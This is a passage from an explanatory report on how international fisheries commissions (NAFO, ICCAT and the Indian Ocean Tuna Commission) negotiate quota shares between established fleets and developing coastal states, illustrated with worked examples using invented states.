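**Buying quota** leaves the founders no worse off, because the newcomer pays them for whatever they give up. It works when the newcomer can earn more from the catch than the sellers can, as when Japan bought whaling fleets for their quotas. Its greatest drawback is unfairness, since latecomers must pay for what the first states received free for past fishing, and poor coastal states may not be able to. The OECD paper adds that states that have paid for quota may resist later cuts in the total, that a few buyers could collect most of the rights, and that trading would need stricter enforcement. It also found that none of the tuna commissions allowed members to buy or sell quota, and that members of other commissions rarely traded even where they could.

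NAFO's members were wary even of much smaller steps. France, on behalf of Saint Pierre and Miquelon, islands off Newfoundland, asked to charter another member's vessel to fish its quota because it had no secure fleet of its own. The proposal covered one vessel a year, and a majority of members would have had to approve each charter. The working group would accept charters only in extraordinary circumstances and for two or three years at most. Norway feared "flag hopping", in which vessels would change flags to use up quotas that would otherwise go unfished.

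### The abstention doctrine

Serdy traces the refusal of newcomers to the "abstention doctrine", which the United States promoted in the 1950s. Under this doctrine, states that had not been fishing a stock should stay out if the existing users were already fishing it fully and managing it for the largest sustainable catch. In a 1952 treaty signed in Tokyo, Japan agreed to stay out of certain North Pacific fisheries, including some for salmon, that Canada and the United States already managed. The legal scholar Shigeru Oda objected that this came close to acquiring ownership through long use and was "completely contrary to the concept of freedom of the high seas". The doctrine never became general law.

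In Serdy's view, the modern case for excluding newcomers bears an "uncomfortable resemblance" to the old doctrine but requires less of the incumbents. The old doctrine at least required them to keep the stock at the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. The states that now exclude others mostly share the blame for depleting the fish, and as a group they have been unwilling to restore the stock to that level, although current law requires it.

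The incumbents can reply that they gave up catches to rebuild the stocks, paid for the research and inspections, and would have no reason to do so again if newcomers took the gains. The new member problem supports this reply, and Serdy accepts part of it, arguing that rules to limit entry are needed because states outside an agreement can undo the restraint of those inside. This is an argument for protecting restraint, but NAFO's members could claim only a mixed record of it after years of exceeded limits and frequent objections. The argument also does not justify giving newcomers a share close to zero, since the founders in the example can give up a quarter of the total before overfishing becomes as attractive as restraint.

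Excluding new members may also weaken the law that existing members rely on. Erik Molenaar, a law of the sea scholar whom Serdy cites, argues that if members kept a state out by defining "real interest" too narrowly, they could not hold it to the Fish Stocks Agreement's duty not to fish the stock, and so would have no right to board its vessels or take other steps against them. NAFO avoided this problem by leaving membership open and limiting only the quota, but a state has little reason to join if it will get almost no quota.

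## Atlantic tunas: developing coastal states against the established fleets

Most coastal states with a claim to the Northwest Atlantic's fish already had a record of catching them, but many with a claim to Atlantic tunas did not. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages tunas and swordfish throughout the Atlantic. It has 60 member countries, according to Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026), and they include African and Latin American states that built their fleets late or are still building them.

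ICCAT's 1966 founding treaty aims at the "maximum sustainable catch" and, as Seto and colleagues note, does not mention dividing it. When the members divided the South Atlantic swordfish catch limit in the 1990s, they relied mainly on past catch.

### South Atlantic swordfish

ICCAT limited the catch of South Atlantic swordfish to 14,620 tonnes a year for 1998 to 2000. Spain received about 40%, Japan about 26% and Brazil 16%. Brazil, South Africa, Namibia and Morocco were among the developing coastal states that in the late 1990s challenged the use of past catch to divide catch limits. They argued that their records were short because their fleets were young, and that a formula based on those records would keep the fleets small. Namibia in particular had little time to build a catch history under its own flag, since it became independent only in 1990 and joined ICCAT in 1999.

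The shares had changed by the early 2010s. The European Union then held about 32% of the 15,000-tonne total, Brazil 26% and Japan 6%. Uruguay, Namibia and South Africa together held about 23%. Brazil's quota had grown by roughly 1,600 tonnes.

Japan gave up the most, about 2,900 tonnes, compared with about 1,000 for the Europeans. But by the end of the 1990s Japanese vessels were catching far less than their quota, so much of what moved to coastal states was quota Japan was not using. The swordfish case shows that latecomers can win large shares from a commission that starts with catch history, but it is weaker evidence that an established fleet will give up fish it is catching.

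### A list of criteria without weights

The challenge also led ICCAT to set up a working group on allocation in 1998, and in 2001 the members adopted its list of criteria. To qualify for a quota, a state must belong to ICCAT or formally cooperate with it, and must be able to apply its rules and supply accurate data. The list then gives some fifteen considerations in four groups:

- past and present fishing, including historical catches
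- the state of the stock and where it lives, including how much of it occurs in national waters
- the circumstances of each state, including small-scale fishers, dependence on the stock, food security and the needs of developing states
- each state's record of compliance, data reporting and research

The criteria on ICCAT's list cover nearly every competing basis for a share, from catch history to zonal attachment and need. Seto and colleagues sort the principles that tuna commissions use into three kinds, all of which appear on ICCAT's list: legitimacy, for states with a historical connection to the fishery; citizenship, for states that contribute to managing it; and equity, for disadvantaged or dependent states.

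The list does not assign weights to its considerations. This is probably because members adopted it by consensus, and assigning weights would have decided the shares. The invented states from the first section show how much the weights can change those shares. Suppose a commission divides one part of the total by late-period catch under the flag rule (50% to Arden, 40% to Brant, 10% to Corra) and the rest by where the fish were caught (20%, 40% and 40%). If catch history has a weight of 80%, Arden gets 44% of the total and Corra gets 16%. If it has a weight of 20%, Arden gets 26% and Corra gets 34%. A delegation that accepted the weights would have accepted the resulting shares for every stock at once, whereas an unweighted list let every delegation keep arguing.

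The conditions attached to the list of criteria favour existing users somewhat more than the list does. Members are to apply the criteria gradually and minimise economic disruption. They also may not sell quota, which rules out the kind of purchase through which Japan took over other countries' whaling quotas. ICCAT revised the criteria in 2015 but again did not say how much weight each should carry. The revised text is a resolution, and ICCAT resolutions do not bind members.

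Negotiators have used the criteria mainly as a source of arguments. When a panel of ICCAT members met in Bilbao in May 2026 to divide yellowfin tuna, Senegal asked for shares that reflected current catches, dependence on the species and the needs of developing coastal states. Brazil stressed artisanal fishing, the United States wanted credit for conservation, and Japan started from historical catch, according to ICCAT's *Report of the Second Intersessional Meeting of Panel 1* (2026). Each could find support in the criteria. In *ICCAT Annual Session 2025* (2025), the International Pole and Line Foundation, which speaks for small-scale tuna fishers, argued that members at that year's meeting had adjusted an allocation table in a way that was neither principled nor transparent.

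### Bigeye: shares for some members, then for more

Bigeye is a valuable tuna. Longliners catch the adults, while purse seiners catch bigeye, often young, around floating objects. ICCAT's total limit for 2016 to 2018 was 65,000 tonnes a year. Seven fleets, led by those of Japan, the European Union and Taiwan, had individual limits that added up to about 57,800 tonnes. ICCAT did not divide the remaining 7,200 tonnes or so among the other fleets. Seto and colleagues therefore class bigeye as allocated for major harvesters and unallocated for minor ones. As the fleets without individual limits grew, the total catch rose to about a fifth above the total limit in 2016 and 2017.

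In 2019 ICCAT's members lowered the total to 62,500 tonnes for 2020 and 61,500 for 2021. Limits were still based on past catch, but the fleets that had caught the most took the largest percentage cuts. ICCAT cut limits above 10,000 tonnes by 21% and those of medium-sized fleets by 17% or 10%. It merely encouraged states that caught less than 1,000 tonnes not to catch more. Japan gave up about 3,700 tonnes of quota, the European Union 3,600 and Taiwan 2,500.

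Members took another five years to reach a longer settlement. Agence Europe's *ICCAT ratifies management measures for tropical tuna stocks* reported that in November 2024 they agreed on a total of 73,011 tonnes, including 6,100 tonnes for "small-scale fishers". In the bigeye table, this means states with small national catches rather than small boats. These states share the 6,100 tonnes, 8% of the total, without individual quotas, while states with large catches have individual limits. Some developing coastal states now have limits of their own, including Morocco with 1,600 tonnes.

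The new total was about 11,000 tonnes higher than the previous one, so members could give latecomers more without taking as much from the established fleets. The next increase raised the question of who should benefit from a recovery, which NAFO's members had also argued over. In *ICCAT* (2025), Europêche, the European fishing industry's association, asked for a higher bigeye total to relieve fleets that had "sacrificed heavily to rebuild the stock". Members did not agree to one that year. In May 2026, Guatemala and seven other states proposed a total of 85,000 tonnes, with proportional increases for every category, including the reserve. Belize, one of the eight, won a larger allocation that November, according to Mattu's *More Tuna for Belize Under New Atlantic Agreement* (2026).

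### Yellowfin: a total without shares

ICCAT has limited yellowfin tuna catches to 110,000 tonnes a year since 2012, but it has never divided that total. The chair of its scientific committee told the Bilbao meeting that catches had been averaging about 141,000 tonnes, which is some 28% above the limit. The estimate for 2025 was about 140,000 tonnes. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that catches had exceeded the limit for twelve years in a row.

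Some members objected to basing yellowfin shares on catches from years when the total was too high. Japan replied that no individual member had overfished, because no shares had been allocated. The reply is self-serving, since Japan's fleet has a long catch record, but it is correct about the rules. If a member exceeds its bigeye limit, ICCAT can deduct the excess from its later quota. Yellowfin has no national limits, so ICCAT cannot assign the extra 31,000 tonnes to particular members or deduct it from their quotas.

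Fishing also doesn't stop when the yellowfin catch reaches the 110,000-tonne total. In the Antarctic, the whaling committee had at least announced a closing date for everyone once the total was near. ICCAT's 2024 measure provides for additional measures if catches exceed the total, but members must first agree on them, and any measure strong enough to work will hurt some fleets more than others. Japan told the meeting that the lack of an effective way to enforce the total was the fundamental problem.

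A member that cut its catch alone would lose catch now and quota later. Suppose it catches 10,000 of the 141,000 tonnes and cuts that by 22%, the cut every member would need to make to reach the limit. Its catch falls by 2,200 tonnes, but the total is still almost 139,000. If ICCAT later divides 110,000 tonnes in proportion to catches from these years, the member's quota will be about 6,200 tonnes instead of the 7,800 it would have received without the cut. Members that expect future shares to be based on catch history therefore have a further reason to keep fishing above the limit. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because tuna fleets also have ordinary commercial reasons to catch more.

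National shares that covered only the largest fleets would not be enough to keep catches within the limit. Bigeye catches exceeded their limit even though seven fleets had quotas, because fleets without quotas could increase their catches. Most of the proposals for yellowfin would leave a smaller gap of the same kind.

### The formulas proposed in 2026

Four proposals at the Bilbao meeting included a special provision for small harvesters.

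| Proposed by | Total | Years that count | Provision for small harvesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 110,000 t | 2022–2024 | 10% of the total for states catching under 1,500 t each |
| European Union | 125,000 t | 2015–2024 | 8,076 t; a state gets its own limit after two years above 1,575 t |
| Guatemala, Belize and six others | 130,000 t | Best five of ten | A reserve; a state gets its own limit if it exceeds 3,500 t |
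| United Kingdom | Left open | Left open | 8–10% of the total; a state gets its own limit after two years above 1,500 t |

Korea's plan was the only one that kept the existing total. It would have given 65% to states catching more than 10,000 tonnes each and 25% to those catching between 1,500 and 10,000, on the principle that the largest fleets should make proportionally larger cuts. Other members thought the plan's three-year reference period was too short and wanted a higher total.

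The European reserve was 6.5% of its proposed total. The United Kingdom pointed out that, judging by the last five years, small harvesters had already caught more than this. Six states could also catch 1,575 tonnes each without crossing the threshold for an individual limit, and together they would take 9,450 tonnes, well above the reserve. A common reserve gives a latecomer room to grow, but if the group exceeds it, it is again hard to assign responsibility for the excess.

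#### Which years should count?

Senegal objected to the European Union's ten-year period because many developing countries had not developed their fisheries by 2015, a concern Gabon and Morocco shared. Guatemala suggested that each state count its best five years out of ten, so that a few poor years would not reduce its share. Morocco replied that this method did not suit a country whose catches had been rising since 2022, and asked for the average of the last four years, including 2025.

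Three hypothetical fleets show why they disagreed. One catches 8,000 tonnes every year. Another catches nothing for six years, then 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tonnes in the next four. A third catches 8,000 tonnes every second year and nothing in between.

| Fleet | Share by ten-year average | Share by best five years | Share by last four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 57% | 40% | 47% |
| Rising | 14% | 20% | 29% |
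| Irregular | 29% | 40% | 24% |

The steady fleet does best under the ten-year average, the rising fleet under the last four years, and the irregular fleet under its best five years. Guatemala, which proposed the best-five method, had caught no yellowfin so far in 2026 and told the meeting it expected to restore its fishing capacity. The European Union rejected a fixed set of recent years partly because limits on bigeye had already held down its yellowfin catches. Both sides could therefore argue that their preferred years corrected for unfair circumstances.

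The treatment of missing data also affects the shares. ICCAT's secretariat calculated several scenarios, then revised them by replacing zeros with blanks for years when a state had not reported. If a state reports 5,000 tonnes in each of five years and does not report in the other five, its ten-year average is 2,500 tonnes with zeros and 5,000 with blanks. Guatemala thought the figures still contained inconsistencies and asked for more time.

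#### Fleets that do not yet exist

Japan accepted that small harvesters had a right to develop their fisheries, but opposed quotas for states without "demonstrated or intended fishing capacity". It argued that such quotas would leave fish unused while active fleets cut back. Nicaragua, which had no active fishery, answered that small harvesters must always keep a guaranteed percentage. Nicaragua's own fishing plan mentioned three purse seiners, but it explained that these were aspirational and that it had no registered vessels. Plans for future fleets had won quota before, when the Soviet Union secured a fifth of the Antarctic whale catch by announcing ships not yet in service. Japan's test would make a state invest before it knew its quota, and would reward building boats in a fishery that already catches too much. A guaranteed share avoids the pressure to build, but may leave some of the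 quota unused.

The developing coastal states and the established fleets also overlap. El Salvador, a co-sponsor of the proposal for 130,000 tonnes, has no Atlantic coast. Two of its three delegates in Bilbao came from the tuna company Calvo, with an office address in Madrid. Panama's delegation included staff of OPAGAC, a Spanish association of tuna-vessel owners whose managing director sat with the European Union. When a foreign company registers a vessel in a developing state, the flag rule credits the catch to that state, so a larger quota for the state may help the same industry that already fishes under European flags. The list of delegates does not show how the companies and the states divide the profits, but it gives reason to doubt that a national quota automatically benefits local fishers.

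The United States, though a developed country, asked members to consider the rights of coastal states, as developing countries do, and said it could not accept restrictions on the growth of its own yellowfin fishery. Japan called this incompatible with collective responsibility. If every member with a plausible case for growth took the same position, members could not keep their shares within any fixed total.

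#### A higher total as a way out

Guatemala defended a limit of 130,000 tonnes as a gradual adjustment that would let members keep to their quotas. A higher limit leaves negotiators with smaller cuts to distribute. From a catch of 141,000 tonnes, a limit of 110,000 requires an average cut of 22%, while 125,000 requires 11% and 130,000 requires 8%.

The scientific advice left some room for a higher total catch limit. ICCAT's scientists estimated that a limit of 125,000 tonnes would give a 55% chance of the stock being in the "green zone" in 2034, meaning that it is neither overfished nor being fished too hard. At Guatemala's request, the scientific committee's chair gave the meeting an interpolated figure of about 129,000 tonnes for a 50% chance, which the full committee had not reviewed. The projections also assumed catch levels for 2023 to 2026, and the chair warned that catches above the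 limit would lower the chances by an amount nobody had yet calculated. Members did not agree on what probability was high enough, and the argument for a higher limit rested partly on catches that had already exceeded the old limit.

The sustainable total also depends on who does the fishing. Purse seiners often set their nets around fish aggregating devices (FADs), floating objects that attract tuna, including young ones. Catching many tuna before they have grown reduces the total weight the stock can yield. The European Union and Guatemala wanted to shorten the yearly ban on FAD fishing, but Japan and the United States strongly opposed shortening it. The European Union and Panama wanted any analysis to include the young fish that longliners catch. The United States refused to settle the total separately from the protection of juveniles and the rights of coastal states, so the disagreement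 about fishing methods became part of the dispute over shares.

### The meeting in Vilamoura

The Bilbao meeting ended without agreement on the total catch limit or a formula for dividing it. An attempt in 2025 had also failed, when members postponed the yellowfin talks but backed a new process to deal with repeated catches above the limit, according to World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota* (2025). Yellowfin and bigeye were among the central issues at the annual meeting in Vilamoura, Portugal, from 16 to 23 November 2026. ICCAT's scientists had repeatedly called for an allocation scheme to keep catches within the limit, but Bylett reports that members again failed to agree on one for yellowfin. The Indian Ocean's tuna commission had already adopted yellowfin quotas for 2027 and 2028, according to Saving Seafood.

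Bylett's account relies on Europêche, whose president, Xavier Leduc, blamed the way members ran the talks. He complained that nobody circulated a common negotiating text until the eve of the meeting's end, and that members set up no formal working group to resolve their differences. He also counted the European Union among the parties that had shown they were willing to find a solution. In May it had acknowledged the objections to its reference period and offered to improve the wording on small harvesters. But members also disagreed on substance. Senegal, Gabon and Morocco had rejected the years used in the European formula, and the United States had refused any limit on its growth. A working group could have clarified those positions, but ICCAT had already held a three-day meeting solely on yellowfin allocation without reconciling them.

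The established fleets also raise compliance as an argument. In 2025, Europêche objected to a new quota for Senegal in another fishery, citing "serious compliance issues" over Senegal's handling of tropical tuna quotas. ICCAT's criteria do make compliance relevant to a member's share, but no member has a national yellowfin limit that it could have broken. For yellowfin, the criterion can therefore distinguish between members only by their conduct on other stocks or under other rules.

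Scientists will assess the yellowfin stock again in 2027. Europêche warns that a lower total catch limit would make the shares harder to negotiate. At 100,000 tonnes, for example, the average cut from recent catches would be 29%, compared with 22% now.

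## The Indian Ocean: negotiating a formula since 2011

ICCAT's members adopted a list of criteria but never gave them weights. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) has tried to write a formula for calculating each member's share. A 2010 resolution called for quotas by 2012, and a committee on allocation criteria first met in 2011. After its sixteenth meeting, in Perth in February 2026, members still disagreed about what the formula should measure, how much each part should count and whether the committee should continue.

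About 20 of IOTC's 29 members are developing coastal states, among them Indonesia, India, Kenya and the Maldives. IOTC can adopt binding measures by a two-thirds majority, so these states could in principle vote through their own formula. But a member that objects to a measure is not bound by it, so the distant-water states could exempt their fleets. The committee has therefore looked for a package that everyone can accept. Its independent chair is Quentin Hanich, who also worked on the comparison of Pacific fleets' catches in and outside their home waters. He told delegates in Perth that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, according to IOTC's *Report of the 16th Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria* (2026).

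### The three parts of the formula

In October 2024 the committee agreed on three criteria and aimed to have a formula ready for adoption in 2027. The formula would first cover yellowfin, bigeye, skipjack and albacore tuna, and swordfish. Hanich then reported the ranges that members might accept for each criterion's share of the total. Members have not agreed on these ranges.

| Part of the formula | Share of the total | Who would receive it |
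|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5–10% | Current members |
| Developing states' needs | 10–25% | Developing states |
| Fishing interest | 65–85% | Members with a catch history, or with a substitute for one |

The baseline would give every member a small amount. If the 29 members split 10% of a 400,000-tonne total equally, each would get about 1,400 tonnes.

The committee has three drafts for dividing the developing states' part. All would give 40% of it, in equal shares, to small island developing states and the least developed countries. The rest would depend on national income and on indicators such as fish consumption and the importance of fish to a country's exports. The percentages in one draft add up to only 80%. States would lose eligibility as they grew richer. They could transfer or trade any quota they did not use, which would partly answer Japan's objection in the Atlantic talks to quotas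 for states without fleets.

A larger part for developing states would leave less for fishing interest, which Hanich argued would harm members' plans to develop their fisheries. Among developing states, it would harm only those with a large enough share of the fishing-interest part. Suppose 20 developing states divide their part equally, and it grows by 15% of the total at the expense of fishing interest. Each gains 0.75% of the total. A state with 5% of the fishing-interest part loses the same amount, so states gain overall only if their share is below 5%. The Maldives has about 11% of the interim yellowfin limits for 2027 and 2028, going by the figures in Moosa (2026), *Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota*. If its share of fishing interest were similar, it would lose from the change, while a neighbour with few boats would gain.

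Coastal states also differ over how to measure need. One member wanted priority for small islands and the least developed countries. Another asked the committee to treat the island territories of large coastal states the same way and to measure the indicators in absolute values, not per head. A total count of people who depend on fish favours a populous country over a small island with a few thousand fishers, which can rank higher per head.

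Even the name of the largest part is in dispute. Hanich's paper replaced "catch history" with "fishing interest". Supporters said that the new term can cover the fisheries that coastal states want to build as well as past catch. Opponents said that past catch fairly represents how the fisheries evolved, and that IOTC had already used it for its recent limits on tropical tunas. Those limits were meant to be temporary, but they have become an argument for basing the permanent formula on past catch, so delay helps the states with long catch records.

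### Who gets the credit for licensed catch

The committee's meeting in Zanzibar in July 2025 produced two options for catch attribution. Under one of them, all past catch in a coastal state's waters would eventually count for that state, after a transition. The other began from the flag rule and would pass only a percentage of the catch to the coastal state over time. In Perth the members merged the two:

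- In year one, X% of a foreign fleet's past catch in a coastal state's waters counts for the coastal state.
- Over the following Z years, this percentage rises in steps to Y% and then stays there.
- The rest of the catch counts for the flag state.

X and Y can be anything from 0 to 100. If both are 0, the result is the flag rule, and if Y is 100, it eventually becomes the coastal rule. The members had agreed on the form of a compromise but were no closer to agreeing on the values of X and Y. In the merged text, the coastal states also gave up the guarantee that they would eventually receive credit for the whole catch.

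This example uses the three invented states' catches from the later period, when Arden, the distant-water state, caught 36,000 of its 60,000 tonnes a year in Corra's waters. Suppose the total is again 90,000 tonnes and 70% of it, or 63,000 tonnes, is allocated under fishing interest, entirely by catch history. X is 10%, Y is 60% and Z is ten years, with equal steps.

| Stage | Licensed catch credited to Corra | Arden | Brant | Corra |
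|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rule, for comparison | 0% | 31,500 t | 25,200 t | 6,300 t |
| Year 1 | 10% | 29,610 t | 25,200 t | 8,190 t |
| Year 6 | 35% | 24,885 t | 25,200 t | 12,915 t |
| Year 11 onwards | 60% | 20,160 t | 25,200 t | 17,640 t |
| Coastal rule, for comparison | 100% | 12,600 t | 25,200 t | 25,200 t |

The length of the transition matters as much as the percentages. Compared with getting its final quota at once, Corra gives up about 52,000 tonnes if Z is ten years and about 99,000 if Z is twenty. For Arden, the ten extra years are worth as much as lowering Y by five percentage points for half a century. The committee noted in Perth that the transition should not go on indefinitely.

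Coastal states base their case on their sovereign rights over the fish in their EEZs. "Some harvesting" members, which IOTC does not name, reply that these catches resulted from the fleets' capacity and the agreements under which they fished. Some members also stressed that tropical tuna migrate, so a fish caught in one state's waters might soon have been in another's. The European Union, Japan and Korea all have distant-water fleets in the region. Like Arden, they stand to lose quota with every increase in X or Y, while coastal states that license foreign boats stand to gain it.

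The harvesting states' argument about access agreements is the weaker part of their case. A licence fee paid for the fish that a vessel took that year, and a coastal state that sold the licence did not agree to give up a future quota. The argument about capacity is stronger, because without Arden's boats most of the catch that Corra now claims would not have been taken. But Corra's legal rights come from where the fish were, so it did not need a fleet to hold them.

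A different weakness of coastal attribution is that it rewards coastal states according to where foreign captains chose to fish. A state that sold few licences, or whose waters foreign fleets avoided because of piracy, would gain little however high X and Y were. Somalia told the committee that future fishing opportunities should not depend solely on "uncorrected historical catch", and asked it to consider where the fish live now.

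Any version of the merged option also requires records of where each fleet fished. Many catches are reported only by one-degree or five-degree squares, and a five-degree square near the equator is about 300 nautical miles across, wider than most EEZs. When a square lies only partly within an EEZ, the committee's draft rules divide its catch in proportion to area. Before the Perth meeting, on Hanich's instructions, IOTC's secretariat changed its simulation to assign such catches to the high seas unless there was evidence of an access agreement or a similar arrangement. If Arden caught 1,000 tonnes in a square that was 30% in Corra's zone, the change would remove 300 tonnes from the catch that Corra could claim. All but one of the members agreed to return to the earlier method, which has its own bias. Industrial catches reported without a location normally count as high-seas catches, so a distant-water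 fleet with poor records can keep more of its catch history.

Some waters also have more than one claimant. Mauritius declared in Perth that no other state could receive an allocation for the Chagos Archipelago or the island of Tromelin. France, which regards Tromelin as French territory, rejected the declaration. The committee cannot settle who owns an island, but under coastal attribution ownership would decide who gets the quota.

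Hanich proposed a way around the deadlock. The coastal state and the flag state would each receive credit for 20% of the licensed catch, and the members would negotiate a transition for the other 60%. If the negotiations failed, the 60% would produce a shared quota that both states could fish in the coastal state's waters, on the coastal state's terms and with priority for vessels based there. In the invented case, Arden and Corra would each get credit for 7,200 tonnes and share the credit for 21,600. The committee dropped the shared quota because members were unsure how it would work. The proposal did not make clear how Arden and Corra would divide the quota each year, so both could have planned to catch the same fish.

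### Access agreements as leverage

An access agreement lets a foreign fleet fish in a coastal state's waters, usually for a fee. Many of the governments that negotiate shares at IOTC also negotiate these agreements with one another, and a distant-water state can use them to pressure its partners.

Suppose Arden catches 36,000 tonnes a year in Corra's waters and pays Corra 200 dollars a tonne, or 7.2 million dollars a year. In the example above, the merged option would bring Corra 1,890 extra tonnes of quota in year one and 11,340 from year eleven. If Corra could lease this quota to other fleets at the same price per tonne, it would earn about 0.4 million dollars in year one and 2.3 million a year from year eleven. Arden could threaten to take its boats elsewhere unless Corra dropped its demand, and Corra would risk losing much more than it could soon gain by refusing. It would lose even more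 if it had canneries that relied on Arden's landings.

Arden's threat to leave has limits, because its fleet presumably fishes in Corra's waters for the good fishing and would lose that by leaving. The threat is most credible when a neighbour offers similar waters on easier terms, which gives coastal states a reason to coordinate. A settlement on attribution would also strengthen Corra's position, because Arden would have a smaller quota of its own and might need Corra's quota as well as its permission to fish. One of the Zanzibar options would have allowed this by letting coastal states grant surplus quota to flag states on agreed terms.

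### A share based on area

Australia proposed a way to give coastal states a claim that does not depend on anyone's past catch. For the fishing-interest part, a member could choose between its catch history and a figure based on the size of its EEZ:

EEZ as a percentage of IOTC's area × regional biomass weighting × recommended total catch

The weighting is above one where a species is plentiful and below one where it is scarce. Australia added it after members pointed out that a large zone does not necessarily contain many tuna. The result approximates zonal attachment, which IOTC cannot apply directly because its data do not show how much tuna each EEZ contains.

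Suppose Corra's zone covers 15% of the area and has a weighting of 1.2, so that its claim is 18%. Under the flag rule its own catch history would give it only 10%, so it chooses area. Arden keeps its history-based claim of 50% and Brant its claim of 40%. The claims now add up to 108%, and the commission would have to scale them down:

| State | Claim | Share after scaling | Part of 63,000 t |
|---|---|---|---|
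| Arden | 50% | 46.3% | 29,167 t |
| Brant | 40% | 37.0% | 23,333 t |
| Corra | 18% | 16.7% | 10,500 t |

Brant neither gained nor lost from attribution, but it loses almost 1,900 tonnes under Australia's option. That option therefore divides coastal states in a way that attribution does not. It helps states with large waters and small fleets, partly at the expense of those that already catch a lot in their own waters.

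The two proposals also affect each other. If the commission adopted the merged attribution option as well, with X, Y and Z as before, Corra's claim based on catch history would start at 13% and rise by 1.5 percentage points a year. Corra would do better to claim by area until year five, when its history-based claim would reach 19%. Members found it hard to judge such effects while discussing one part of the formula at a time, and asked for Australia's option to be added to the simulation tool.

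One member objected that the size of an EEZ alone does not show an interest in the fishery. Another wanted to offer the option only to coastal states without a catch history, so that a state with large waters and a large fleet could not pick whichever figure was higher. The committee agreed that an independent scientist should review the method if IOTC could find money outside its regular budget. In May 2026 the full commission supported further work on combining EEZ size and regional biomass with past catch, according to IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026). The commission is therefore considering a basis for shares that does not come from catch records, though no member is committed to a weighting.

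### Small-scale fishing

A formula covering only industrial fleets would leave out much of the Indian Ocean's catch. IOTC's secretariat estimates that about 40% of the catch of the five main species is classed as "artisanal/coastal", but describes the data as very poor and the estimate as probably too low. IPNLF, the pole-and-line foundation that also took part in the Atlantic debate, puts the artisanal share of the IOTC catch at 50%.

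The label covers both subsistence fishers near the shore and vessels that Hanich called semi-industrial. He proposed letting each coastal state identify its own small-scale fleets. Critics feared that some states would call large vessels "artisanal" to escape their quotas. India wants a permanent exemption for artisanal and small-scale fishing in coastal states' EEZs, and would include every tuna vessel under 24 metres that fishes only in national waters. It cites the Fish Stocks Agreement's protection for subsistence and small-scale fishers, and argues that quotas designed for industrial fishing would harm millions of coastal households. Other members replied that exempting so much of the catch would make it hard to keep the total within scientific advice.

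A draft from Perth would narrow the exemption to small, owner-operated boats that fish mainly for domestic consumption. Each coastal state would estimate these boats' catch, and the commission or the state would set that amount aside. The draft does not specify whether the amount would come out of the state's own allocation. If it were subtracted from the total catch limit before the limit was divided, other states' allocations would shrink too. With a 400,000-tonne limit and 40% set aside, all the other fleets would share 240,000 tonnes.

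The exemption could also push the catch above the total limit. IOTC would notify a state only if its exempt boats exceeded the set-aside by more than 20%, and would review their special treatment only after repeated excesses. If 160,000 tonnes were set aside, small-scale fleets could catch an extra 32,000 tonnes a year, or 8% of the whole limit, without IOTC notifying any state. If a narrower definition reduced the exempt boats' share to 10% of the total, the same margin would allow 8,000 extra tonnes.

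Many coastal states also face a difficult choice about small boats, which account for much of their recorded catch. If the formula leaves these boats out, their catch may no longer support a claim to quota for the larger vessels the state wants to build. If it includes them, the state has a longer catch history but may have to enforce a quota on thousands of fishers whose catches it can barely count.

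The committee agreed to gather information on subsistence fishing, define the boats that deserve special treatment, estimate their catch and only then decide how to treat them. Some members want all this done before they negotiate the rest of the formula. In May 2026 IOTC gave members five more years to submit historical catch data, and noted that this could delay the committee. The European Union had proposed extending the register of authorised vessels to improve knowledge of coastal fleets, but that part of its proposal was dropped after members objected.

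### Newcomers

The baseline would go only to current members. The committee reserved no quota for new members and left their treatment to be decided case by case when they join. This avoids another argument about percentages, but existing members cannot know how much of their shares they might later have to give up, and a state considering membership cannot know what it would get. NAFO at least warned newcomers to expect very little. IOTC already has two possible candidates, Liberia and Panama, which take part as cooperating non-members.

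Taiwan is a harder case because it has a fishing fleet in the region but is not itself a member. Its representatives, who attend as "invited experts", asked in Perth for their fleet to be treated like other distant-water fleets under the baseline. A rule that covered only members would give that fleet no baseline share, though its catches still count against the total.

### Whether to keep the committee

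By 2026 some members doubted that the talks were worth continuing. They argued in Perth that IOTC now had catch limits for the three tropical tunas and an agreed procedure for setting the swordfish total. They also argued that the committee had made little progress in 15 years, at considerable cost. One member wanted to end the committee, and another proposed suspending it until members made concrete progress on the main disputes.

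Several others wanted to keep it as the only forum dedicated to allocation. Coastal states added that interim limits do not give them enough certainty to invest in boats and ports. At the commission's May session in the Maldives, some members also warned that states could seek arrangements outside IOTC if they fail to agree on shares.

Interim limits show that a commission can restrict catches without a permanent formula, so ending the committee would not necessarily end the limits. But members would still have to divide each new total, and the states that benefit from using past catch would have even less reason to accept another basis. Keeping the committee would preserve a place to negotiate an alternative, but it would not give those states a reason to give up quota.

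Members also disagreed about how to speed up the work. Hanich suggested that each member send him the numbers it wanted, with supporting data and principles, so he could draft a proposal. Some thought it was too early to discuss numbers, while others wanted to use his approach in parallel or as a backup. In May he suggested covering two topics per meeting, but several members objected that this would take years. Korea proposed binding terms of reference containing principles for allocation, and the commission deferred them. Some members said the commission had already decided against terms of reference, and others did not think a temporary committee's terms should be binding.

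The commission kept the committee for the time being and asked it to meet online in October 2026. Delegates were to decide whether the workplan could be revised and whether an in-person meeting, tentatively planned for India on 2–4 February 2027, would be useful. IOTC's *17th Meeting of the Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria (TCAC)*, the official notice, set the online meeting for 13 and 14 October and listed one of the two vice-chair posts as vacant. Nobody had stood for it in Zanzibar or Perth. The committee had hoped its formula would be adopted in 2027, but some members want the commission to consider ending the committee at that year's session unless there is clear progress by then.

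## The Indian Ocean: yellowfin limits without a formula

IOTC's members had to limit yellowfin catches long before they had a formula for sharing them. In 2015 the commission declared the stock overfished and still subject to overfishing, according to *An Overview of Oman's Yellowfin Tuna Fishery and Potential Non-Compliance* (2026), a paper for the commission's latest annual session. This meant that too few adult fish were left and fleets were still catching them too fast. The members responded with a series of interim measures based mainly on past catch. Several of the states that disliked their limits opted out.

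### Cuts from past catch, 2016–2021

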